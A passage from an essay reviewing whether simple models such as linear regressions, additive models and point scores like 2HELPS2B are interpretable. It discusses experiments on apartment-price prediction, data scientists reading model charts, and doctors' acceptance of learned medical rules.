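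Because there are many good models, designers can often choose coefficients that experts find plausible with little loss of accuracy. Ustun and Rudin's sign constraints use this freedom. But experts then learn little from the signs, because the designer chose them in advance. A hospital that required a positive coefficient for the second reading would get model B, but it could have had model C with the same accuracy.

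### A straight line through a curve

In every case so far, a linear model could represent the true relationship. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) warns that coefficients are a poor guide to the size of an effect when the relationship is curved.

Suppose that both very thin and very heavy people are at risk of some illness. The risk score is 100 at a body mass index (BMI) of 15, zero at 25 and 100 again at 35. If there are equally many people on both sides of 25, the best straight line is flat, so the model gives BMI a coefficient of zero although BMI completely determines the risk. Suppose also that people at both extremes see their doctor more often. The number of visits then predicts the illness, and a linear model gives it a positive coefficient although the visits do no harm. Checking covariances doesn't reveal the problem, because visits increase with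 risk while BMI has no overall linear trend with it.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using data on 79 features of 14,407 people from a US health survey. They kept the real features but simulated each person's risk of death from age and BMI alone, adding the two effects and passing the sum through an S-shaped curve. The age effect was always linear, while the BMI effect changed from linear to U-shaped in ten steps, which produced 11 datasets. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression with a penalty that favours few features and a boosting model of up to 1,000 decision trees. They then used Shapley values to measure the total weight each model gave to the 77 features that did not affect the outcome.

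When the relationship was nearly linear, the logistic regression was more accurate than the trees. But even a moderate curve led it to put weight on irrelevant features, and this weight grew with the curvature. These features were related to age and BMI in non-linear ways, so the model could use them to approximate the curve, as with the doctor's visits. This made its predictions slightly more accurate but its coefficients much less informative. The trees relied on age and BMI at every level of curvature.

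Lundberg and colleagues conclude that a tree model can be more interpretable than a linear one, and preferable even when the two are equally accurate. This is false if "interpretable" means that a person can compute the output, since nobody could work through 1,000 trees by hand. But they show that a model too large to compute by hand can give a more accurate picture of which features matter, if people have a good method for examining it.

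The experiment favoured the trees in some ways. The researchers added no random noise to the outcome, but real data contain noise, which a flexible model can fit as if it were a pattern. They also didn't include an additive model, which could have represented the U-shape with a single readable curve. An analyst who plotted the outcome against BMI would probably have noticed the curve and added a term for it. The result is a good reason to check for curves before interpreting a linear model, but a weaker reason to replace linear models with trees.

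### What an expert could notice

When a doctor sees only a model's features and coefficients, the problem she is most likely to catch is a sign that changes with the feature set. If vaccination appears to raise the risk of flu, she will be suspicious, and she can see that age is missing from the formula. A pneumonia model in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death gave experts a similar reason to ask questions. But if an omitted feature distorts a coefficient in the direction the doctor expected, she will probably take it as confirmation.

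She might notice the curved relationship if she already knows that both thin and heavy people are at risk, because a coefficient near zero for BMI would then look wrong. Large coefficients for features with no plausible connection to the illness would be another clue. If the U-shape is unknown to medicine, she can't detect it from the coefficients, but she would see it in a plot of the model's errors against BMI.

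She can't tell from a single model that many good alternatives exist. Coefficients of 2 and −1 on two nearly identical readings might make her suspicious, but models A and B each look reasonable on their own. Someone has to refit the model with other samples or settings to find out how much the coefficients could vary.

Suppressor variables are the most misleading case, because an expert who notices something odd can make the wrong decision. A doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages may reject the disease score because it subtracts points for age, although it is perfectly accurate. If she also knows that normal blood pressure rises by half a point a year, she could recognise the subtraction as a correction, but the formula doesn't contain that information. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that measures of feature importance alone can't distinguish a model that removes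 unwanted variation from one that has learned a shortcut, such as a watermark that happens to appear on images of one kind. The doctor would also need the patients' data to check whether older patients actually get lower scores.

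## Does seeing how a model works help people rely on it correctly?

A doctor who checks the disease score for suspicious coefficients has the time and a reason to do so. Most users are busy with the case in front of them and have to decide whether to follow a prediction, perhaps with the formula shown beside it. If visible coefficients support justified trust, people who see them should follow the model where it does well and depart from it where it fails.

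*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices, nearly always with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied how they presented the model but kept its predictions the same, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

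### A formula for apartment prices

The researchers fitted their model to sales on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. One version has two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000. A real apartment with one bathroom and that area sold for $849,000. The other version keeps these three numbers and adds six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions explain 82% of the variation in prices. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, and showed participants only the rounded price.

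They also invented an apartment that the model would get wrong. It has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the two-feature formula gives a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms nearly double it even though they leave less room for everything else.

A linear model can't avoid this, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there are. In most homes extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms, so the large coefficient does little harm. The coefficient describes price differences among the apartments people normally build, and doesn't reliably predict the effect of adding two bathrooms to a small one. In a milder case from the real data, the two-feature model valued an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1.19 million, but the apartment sold for $649,000.

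### Better guesses about the model, but no better use of it

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Four groups saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients shown or hidden, and a fifth group had no model. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, even if their model used only two.

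Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each estimate. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The two unusual apartments always came last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

Simulation error is the gap between what a participant expects the model to predict and what it actually predicts. Deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price. If a participant expects the model to predict $900,000, sees that it predicts $1 million, and then estimates $1,050,000, the simulation error is $100,000 and the deviation is $50,000. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments were as follows.

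| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

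Seeing the coefficients of the two-feature model reduced the simulation error by about a third. With eight features, the people who could see the coefficients had the largest simulation error of any group. Perhaps many of them guessed instead of doing eight multiplications.

Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it better. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the two-feature model with visible coefficients more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones. But the average deviations from the two models' predictions, $155,000 and $151,000, differed by no more than chance would explain. People reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely.

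People would have done better to follow the model's predictions. The two-feature model's average error on these ten apartments is about $178,000, lower than any group's. Having a model helped a great deal, as the last column of the table shows, but people lost part of the benefit by adjusting its predictions.

The invented apartment with three bathrooms produced the most surprising result. The model's rounded prediction for it was $1.5 million, which was too high. The researchers expected people who could see the coefficients to be better at catching this mistake. But those people, who could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, lowered the prediction only to about $1.43 million on average, while people who could not see the coefficients lowered it to about $1.31 million.

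For the real apartment with two bathrooms, all four groups' estimates were about equally close to the model's prediction. But people who saw the coefficients made less accurate estimates, and the group without a model was the most accurate.

New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, which might have made people reluctant to disagree with the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, and the results were similar. Simulation error was $12,000 for the two-feature model with visible coefficients and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others. Deviation was between $14,000 and $16,000 in every condition. For the three-bathroom apartment, participants' estimates averaged roughly $140,000 with visible coefficients and $130,000 with hidden ones.

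### Asking for an estimate before showing the model

Deviation is an imperfect measure of reliance. Someone whose estimate ends up close to the model's may have moved towards it or may have agreed with it from the start. For the third experiment, with 999 participants in the analysis, the researchers therefore used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

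If a participant first estimates $1 million, the model predicts $1.5 million, and the participant then revises this to $1.3 million, the weight of advice is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means adopting the model's prediction, and 0 means ignoring it.

Participants now estimated all twelve prices before they learned about the model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. They did not have to guess what the model would predict. One extra group saw the predictions of the hidden eight-feature model under the label "Human Expert".

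The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both models with visible coefficients, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. It was 0.61 for advice labelled as coming from a human expert, so the label made no real difference. The difference in the planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was again within the range of chance.

However, that comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients. When the researchers separated the two, visible coefficients increased the weight of advice (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). But they had not preregistered this comparison, and in the first experiment participants who saw the coefficients relied on the model slightly less. The results suggest that any effect on ordinary cases is small and depends on the procedure.

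The harm from visible coefficients disappeared in this experiment. People who saw them corrected the model's predictions for the two unusual apartments as well as anyone else. One likely reason is that they had already looked at each apartment and estimated its price without a formula to distract them. But the experiment also had a shorter training phase and no guessing step, so it doesn't prove that the early estimates were responsible.

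The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because of a problem in a pilot study. Participants in the pilot saw the model after each apartment, and those with the visible two-feature model soon began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the formula and were pricing new apartments with it. This is some evidence that a short linear model can teach people something, as Michie's criterion requires, although they would also have learned the model's flaws, such as adding $350,000 for a third bathroom.

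### Warning people about unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. One was information overload, since a screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment's odd number of bathrooms. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or stated. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. The model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment was too high, and people who could see a short formula guessed it accurately, so their anchor was too high as well. People with a hidden model often assumed that it would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed below its actual prediction and had a better anchor.

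In the fourth experiment, 800 participants used the two-feature model, again with its coefficients shown or hidden. The researchers dropped the guessing step to remove the anchor. Participants saw two unusual apartments, the one from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For half of the participants, a message above each of these warned that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. These were the average estimates.

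| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |
| Coefficients shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, seeing the coefficients again led people to correct the model less, by about $110,000 per apartment. Nobody made guesses about the model, so guessing can't have caused this. With the warning, everybody corrected more, and the remaining differences between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't were not statistically significant.

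The researchers conclude that overload is the likely cause. Their unplanned analysis of the first two experiments is consistent with this. People who saw all eight coefficients had the most information on their screens, and they were the worst at simulating the model, deviated most from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates.

But if too much information causes the harm, eight coefficients should make people much worse than two at spotting the strange apartment, and the researchers saw no strong effect of that kind. The fourth experiment also produced the harm with only two coefficients and a constant. Perhaps the formula also persuades people. A participant who sees three bathrooms turn into $1,050,000 has a reason for the high price that someone with a hidden model lacks. The warning would remove the difference under either explanation, because it tells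 people what to look for. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* acknowledges that the study did not record what people were thinking or looking at. Tracking participants' eye movements would help to separate the two explanations.

No one corrected the model's mistakes by much, either. Even with a warning, people valued the larger apartment at $1.27 million, over $400,000 more than the same formula gives for that floor area with one bathroom. Hiding the coefficients made people somewhat less wrong, but they were still not good at noticing the model's mistakes.

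### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Perhaps people need training to benefit from seeing inside a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build and check models for a living. They watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model, and five used boosted decision trees with SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values. The two models were about equally accurate.

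The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Predicted income therefore jumped at 38. Four of the eleven participants noticed that something was wrong. Only one questioned a feature that listed federal employees under three different names. Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the additive model said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

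Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, as they should have. Among them, users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. Users of the additive model also read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort. This supports the view that a readable model has an advantage over a post-hoc explanation.

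But the false charts did not significantly change people's views on whether the model was ready for use. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it, and few voiced suspicion of the data or the model. Only 5.6% accurately described the scale on the charts for individual predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the curves. Participants who had more machine learning experience or read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model.

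Kaur and colleagues' study shows that most specialists who look at an interpretable model can miss a fault that is plainly visible in it. The study had no group that worked without charts, so the results don't show that the charts made anyone worse at finding faults. Perhaps nobody would have found the jump at 38 without the curve for age.

### Do people find simple models easier to understand?

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared simple and opaque models. The 168 participants who worked in schools used models that predict which pupils will fail, and the 168 who worked in real estate used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one simple model (either a linear regression with its formula and cut-off or a decision tree with its diagram) and one opaque model (a random forest, with or without a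 SHAP chart).

Participants had to predict the model's output for one pupil or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did no better on either task with the simple models. With the linear model, people were good at naming the most important feature. 72 of 77 school workers picked the pupil's first-year grade, and 71 of 84 real estate workers picked the grade of the house. But they were relatively poor at predicting the model's output, which is the task the computational definition is about. Bell and colleagues suggest that a formula shows people how the model works in general, but predicting an output means working through one case.

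Many people found the formula confusing. Of the 77 school workers who saw the linear model, 41 gave it a high confusion score, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the random forest without a chart. Bell and colleagues' statistical analysis shows that participants in both fields rated the simple models as significantly more confusing than the opaque ones. This contradicts their discussion, where they report no difference between the two types of model on any of their four measures.

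The comparison is weaker evidence against linear models than it looks, because everyone, including people given the random forest, received a short, readable overview of how important each feature was. People could often guess the "opaque" model's output by checking whether the most important features were high or low. In the housing study, though, people given the forest without a SHAP chart were significantly worse at predicting its output than people given a decision tree were at predicting the tree's. Some participants also misread the question about the most important feature and answered for the single pupil or house. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that opaque models are just as easy to understand, though it is good evidence that a printed formula can put people off.

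Bell and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to make a decision with the model's help. Their results concern understanding, and the apartment experiments show that understanding a model's output better doesn't necessarily help people rely on it better.

### More favourable results from 2025

Two newer studies are more encouraging. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for rental bikes, and some could see charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Those with the charts had a lower average error than those without, whether or not they could adjust the model's predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090) and may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people learned from the charts how features such as the weather relate to demand, much as participants in the apartment pilot seem to have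 learned the formula.

The clearest benefit appears in a medical study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), in which people used an AI system to help detect arousals, brief disturbances of sleep. People who received transparent help outperformed those who received opaque help by an average of 18% in relative F1, a score that is higher when people find more real events and add fewer false ones. The advantage was about 30% when they used the system for quality control. Participants also rated the transparent version as more useful and more trustworthy. The improvement was not significant on a cruder measure, the total number of arousals counted.

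Quality control usually means checking work that someone has already done. If it meant that here, the larger benefit fits the third apartment experiment, in which seeing the coefficients did no harm once people had formed their own opinion. But marking events in a night's recording is very different from pricing an apartment. A transparent system may help by showing which part of the recording to recheck, and a list of coefficients doesn't do that.

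### How far do the apartment results carry?

The participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople. This is a serious limitation, because the usefulness definition is about people who know the domain. An estate agent would probably have noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment whether or not they saw the formula, and would know roughly what a bathroom is worth. Jacovi and colleagues argue that laypeople often can't judge a model's reasoning, so we would expect little benefit here. Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists shows that professional training doesn't guarantee a benefit, but those participants were experts in models, not in census data or incomes.

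Participants received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50 and earned nothing extra for accuracy, so they had little reason to study the coefficients. Someone about to spend a million dollars would look harder. But the low stakes affected everyone equally, and participants who couldn't see the coefficients still corrected the model more. Routine work can also resemble the experiment. A loan officer with forty applications to process before the end of the day may give each formula no more attention than the participants did.

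The strongest objection is that the results may come from how the model was displayed, rather than from its being linear. The harm went away when participants made their own estimates first or saw a warning, although the coefficients were the same. The particular features may have mattered too. People with the two-feature model could see that it left out six facts, and may have thought it too crude. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because that total is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have taken this for an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such effects, and they recommend hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them.

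This objection limits what we can conclude about linear models in general, but it also counts against the claim that they are interpretable in themselves. If the same formula helps people in one screen layout and harms them in another, its form alone doesn't determine whether they use it well.

### What the results mean for the two definitions

These experiments support the computational definition fairly well. The short visible model was the easiest to simulate, as defenders of the definition would expect. The result for eight features fits the definition less well. People guessed that model's prediction less accurately when they saw the coefficients than when they didn't, even though anyone with a calculator could have worked it out in a few minutes. Most of them seem not to have tried. A hospital that chooses a score because its nurses could check it should find out whether they do.

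By the usefulness definition, the two-feature model was not interpretable for these participants when they saw it without a warning. They could predict its output better than that of any other version, but they followed it no more closely where it was reliable and departed from it less where it was badly wrong. Neither simulatability nor stated confidence can therefore substitute for evidence of justified trust. Stated confidence rose slightly in the first experiment without any change in behaviour.

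Yet the same coefficients were very useful to the researchers. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom was too much for a small apartment, worked out which apartments the model would overprice, and built their test cases around them. With an opaque model, they would have had to search for such failures by trial and error. They had read the formula in advance to find its weak points, whereas the participants saw it while trying to price an apartment. A bank could similarly have its risk managers look for cases where a linear model will fail, then warn loan officers whenever one comes up.

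## What have domain experts accepted and rejected in simple models?

The evidence on how domain experts respond to simple models is patchier than the evidence on laypeople. Much of it comes from medicine, where researchers have been showing learned models to doctors since the 1980s. Some of these doctors rejected models that were very easy to compute.

### Physicians who wanted all the evidence

Small models are not always the most interpretable to doctors. Programs that build decision trees usually prune them afterwards, which leaves only a few findings on each path. Kononenko reports in *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* that, in many cases, physicians felt such a tree described the diagnoses very poorly and told them too little.

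They preferred the explanations from a method called naive Bayes. It starts with how common an outcome is and then adjusts the probability for each finding, treating the findings as independent among patients with the same outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustments simply add up:

log₂ P(outcome, given all findings) = log₂ P(outcome) + sum of contributions

contribution of a finding = log₂ [P(outcome, given the finding) / P(outcome)]

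Each finding contributes a fixed number of bits, so this is a linear model whose features are yes-or-no findings. One bit in favour doubles the probability, and one bit against halves it. In Kononenko's example, the program correctly predicted that a patient with a hip fracture would recover without complications. Of the 15 contributions, the table lists the three largest in favour of that prediction and the three largest against it.

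| Finding | Bits |
|---|---|
| Joint replacement and anticoagulant drugs | +0.63 |
| Health before the injury recorded as "other" | +0.52 |
| More than 10 days between injury and operation | +0.42 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| Fracture of type III on the Garden scale | −0.30 |
| Female | −0.19 |
| The nine other contributions together | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.98 |

The findings therefore nearly double the probability of an uncomplicated recovery. The long wait raises that probability, but this is no reason to delay operations, because coefficients can be misleading about causes. Physicians rated this kind of explanation very good. They felt that the program worked much as they do, by adding up the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Kononenko considers the program's use of all the available findings one of its main advantages.

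This evidence comes from long discussions with physicians rather than an experiment, and Kononenko was enthusiastic about the method. The same overview rates decision trees slightly above naive Bayes for the transparency of the whole model, and slightly below it for explaining single decisions. A doctor may well want a short tree for an overview of a disease and a long sum for a decision about one patient.

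Alex Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*, that the number of rules or features in a model doesn't capture what they mean to the reader, and that experts may distrust a model that seems too simple for the problem. In about 3,000 judgments by lay crowd workers, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

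The crowd study relates its results to cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people wrongly judge a combination of conditions to be more probable than one of the conditions alone. A preference for longer explanations is therefore sometimes a mistake. Kononenko's physicians had a better reason for their preference, because naive Bayes was more accurate than all six of its competitors, including the trees, on five of eight medical problems.

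### Rules that neurologists would not follow

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, distinguished a model's size from its agreement with medical knowledge. Their program classified people as healthy or showing early signs of dementia, using their age, sex, education and answers to two short tests of memory and orientation. In practice, doctors add up the question scores and compare the total with a threshold, which is itself a linear model. Every learning method the researchers tried was more accurate than this threshold.

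But the learned rules could be bizarre. One list classified people as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. The program built the rule one condition at a time, each time adding the condition that best separated the remaining patients. Later choices are based on fewer patients, so they can reflect chance patterns. Several conditions also often work about equally well, and the program has no information about which of them makes medical sense.

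The researchers addressed this with monotonicity constraints. For each question, they specified whether errors make dementia more or less likely, and the program ignored any condition that contradicted this. Accuracy, averaged over 50 random splits of the data, was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. When they reversed every constraint, so that old age counted as a sign of health, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. The drop was statistically significant, but someone looking at accuracy alone could easily have missed that the rules were backwards.

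Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 printed rule lists when screening patients. Half of the lists were learned with constraints.

| | Average without constraints | Average with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The second neurologist's ratings are better evidence because the first had worked on the project for about a year and knew what it was trying to show, while the second had no connection with it. In the second neurologist's ratings, the correlation between willingness and the number of violated constraints had a magnitude of 0.62, while the correlation between willingness and the number of conditions was only 0.02.

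Length may still matter to neurologists. These lists averaged between four and five conditions, so the study couldn't show what happens with 50. Removing the nonsense was also far from enough to make the lists acceptable, as the second neurologist's average of 2.38 shows.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle returned to the question in 2001 with a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* reports that the constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others and that experts were, on average, more willing to use them. The abstract of a US research award listed by Grantome gives other reasons why experts distrust accurate models. Some models leave out factors that experts consider relevant, as the pruned trees did. Experts also want a model to change little when the data change slightly, which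 is hard to guarantee when many different models fit almost equally well.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

The neurologists could recognise a bad rule because it contradicted what every doctor knows about dementia. But in the best-known case of this kind, the odd rule accurately described the patients.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals would admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and also safer for people who don't need to be in hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived.)

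A program that learned readable rules from one of the pneumonia datasets concluded that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of these patients would die at home and 5% in intensive care. The records would show only the 5% rate. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would send these patients home, without the care that had made their risk look low.

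Testing the model on held-out patients would not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Correcting the model would, if anything, make it look slightly less accurate on such a test.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend against admitting them. They decided to go ahead only with intelligible models. The logistic regression had a negative coefficient for asthma too, but people could see it and change it to zero or a positive number.

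About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted two additive models to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. One model had a term for each of the 46 features. The other added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. The researchers also used the method on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were as follows.

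| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models were about as accurate as the opaque ones, or slightly more accurate. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of this work, the new pneumonia model also matched the best neural networks from the 1990s.

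The new model learned the asthma pattern again, since the pattern is in the data. But asthma has its own graph, which shows lower risk for patients who have it. An expert can delete this term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care, and said they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed this.

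The graphs also showed how the hospitals had recorded heart rate. The value was zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because staff had entered every pulse in the normal range as zero. A clinician needs to know this before interpreting the curve, and would have had little chance of learning it from a neural network.

The model has 56 terms, some of them heat maps, so it is too large for anyone to hold in mind, and few people would want to compute its output by hand. Experts could still find a dangerous fault in it by looking at one term at a time, so decomposability helped them rather than simulatability.

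The asthma term is weaker evidence than it first appears, however, because Caruana and colleagues had known to look for it since the 1990s. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed planted faults that were just as visible. The terms for chest pain and lung disease are better evidence that reading a model can lead to new suspicions, although nobody had yet established whether they were correct.

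### A seizure score that doctors add up by hand

A scoring system takes much less effort to understand. 2HELPS2B, for example, uses six findings, each worth a few points, to estimate whether a hospital patient will have epileptic seizures.

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. In an analysis of more than 20,000 critically ill adults, continuous EEG found non-convulsive seizures in around one patient in six (*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*). But continuous monitoring is laborious and expensive, and monitoring some patients for a long time can leave others without access (*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*). Hospitals would therefore like to know from a short first recording which patients need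 a longer one.

The name of the score is also its instructions.

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 hertz | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| L | Periodic or rhythmic patterns on one side of the brain, or independent periodic ones on both | 1 |
| P | Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
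| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may be seizures | 2 |

The total gives the risk through the same S-shaped curve as in logistic regression, with log-odds equal to the points minus 3.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizures | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% or more |

For example, the first recording of a patient who had a seizure last year might show isolated epileptic discharges and a periodic pattern on the left side that repeats once a second. The patient gets one point each for the past seizure (S), the discharges (E) and the left-sided pattern (L), but none for 2H because the pattern is too slow. Three points mean a risk of 50%. If the recording had also shown brief rhythmic discharges, the total would be 5 and the risk 88%. Nobody has to calculate the curve because a seven-column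 table gives the risk for every possible total.

It may seem that one could get such points by fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the coefficients. But rounding can ruin a model. If five features each have a coefficient of 0.4, a patient with all five gets 2 points before rounding and none afterwards. The method behind the seizure score, Risk-SLIM, instead searches among whole numbers from the start. As set out in appliedAI Institute's *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?*, a set of lecture slides, it minimises

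logistic loss + C × number of features used

with every coefficient restricted to an allowed range of whole numbers. The logistic loss for a patient is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with 5 points who has a seizure adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a single point who has a seizure adds 2.13. Ustun and Rudin's simplest version counted misclassified cases instead, but a score that has to produce probabilities needs a loss that depends on them.

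The search is difficult because ten features with whole-number coefficients between −10 and 10 allow about 17 trillion combinations. Ustun and Rudin represent each coefficient by a set of yes-or-no variables, one for each allowed value, and at most one of them can be "yes". This turns training into a standard type of problem called integer programming. Software for these problems can discard huge groups of combinations at once by proving that none of them beats the best one found so far.

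In cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest, 2HELPS2B had an average AUC of 0.819. Its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by an average of 2.7 percentage points. According to the appliedAI Institute's slides, this matches the accuracy of the best alternatives, and doctors can ignore the recommendation or recalibrate the score when they have new information.

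Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, later applied the score to 670 routine recordings from a medical intensive care unit. Doctors had requested more than three quarters of these because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness, and an earlier seizure was the most common of the score's risk factors. The S item may separate patients less well in a group like this, because so many of them get the point for an earlier seizure.

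Another study, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, looks at whether the score is related to patients waking up after sedation and to deaths in hospital. Nobody chose the points to predict these outcomes, so a doctor with good grounds for trusting the score on seizures doesn't yet have any for trusting it on survival.

Predicting seizures well may not save lives either. In a Swiss trial with 364 patients, continuous EEG detected more seizure activity than two 20-minute recordings, but about as many patients in each group had died after six months. The score can help a hospital decide whom to monitor, but it doesn't show how much monitoring helps those patients.

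For its purpose, 2HELPS2B meets both definitions better than any other model discussed so far. Adding up the score takes seconds. EEG specialists already look for each item, and the score adds up evidence the way Kononenko's physicians said they do. A neurologist who has just given the patient an anti-seizure drug can see that the score doesn't include the drug and adjust the estimate.

But the two definitions apply to different people here. A nurse or a schoolchild could compute the risk once someone has ticked the six boxes, but recognising the patterns in the recording takes years of training. The validation figures also measure the score's accuracy. To test justified trust directly, researchers would have to compare doctors who use 2HELPS2B with doctors who use an equally accurate but opaque tool, and see which group is better at overruling the tool's mistakes.

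### What lenders' expectations cost in accuracy

Lenders also firmly expect the risk of default to rise with a borrower's debts and number of late payments, and to fall with income. In a linear model, they can impose each expectation just by fixing the sign of a coefficient. But many lenders would like to use boosted trees, which have no coefficients. Software packages for these models therefore offer monotonicity constraints, which rule out any split or output value that would move the prediction in the wrong direction.

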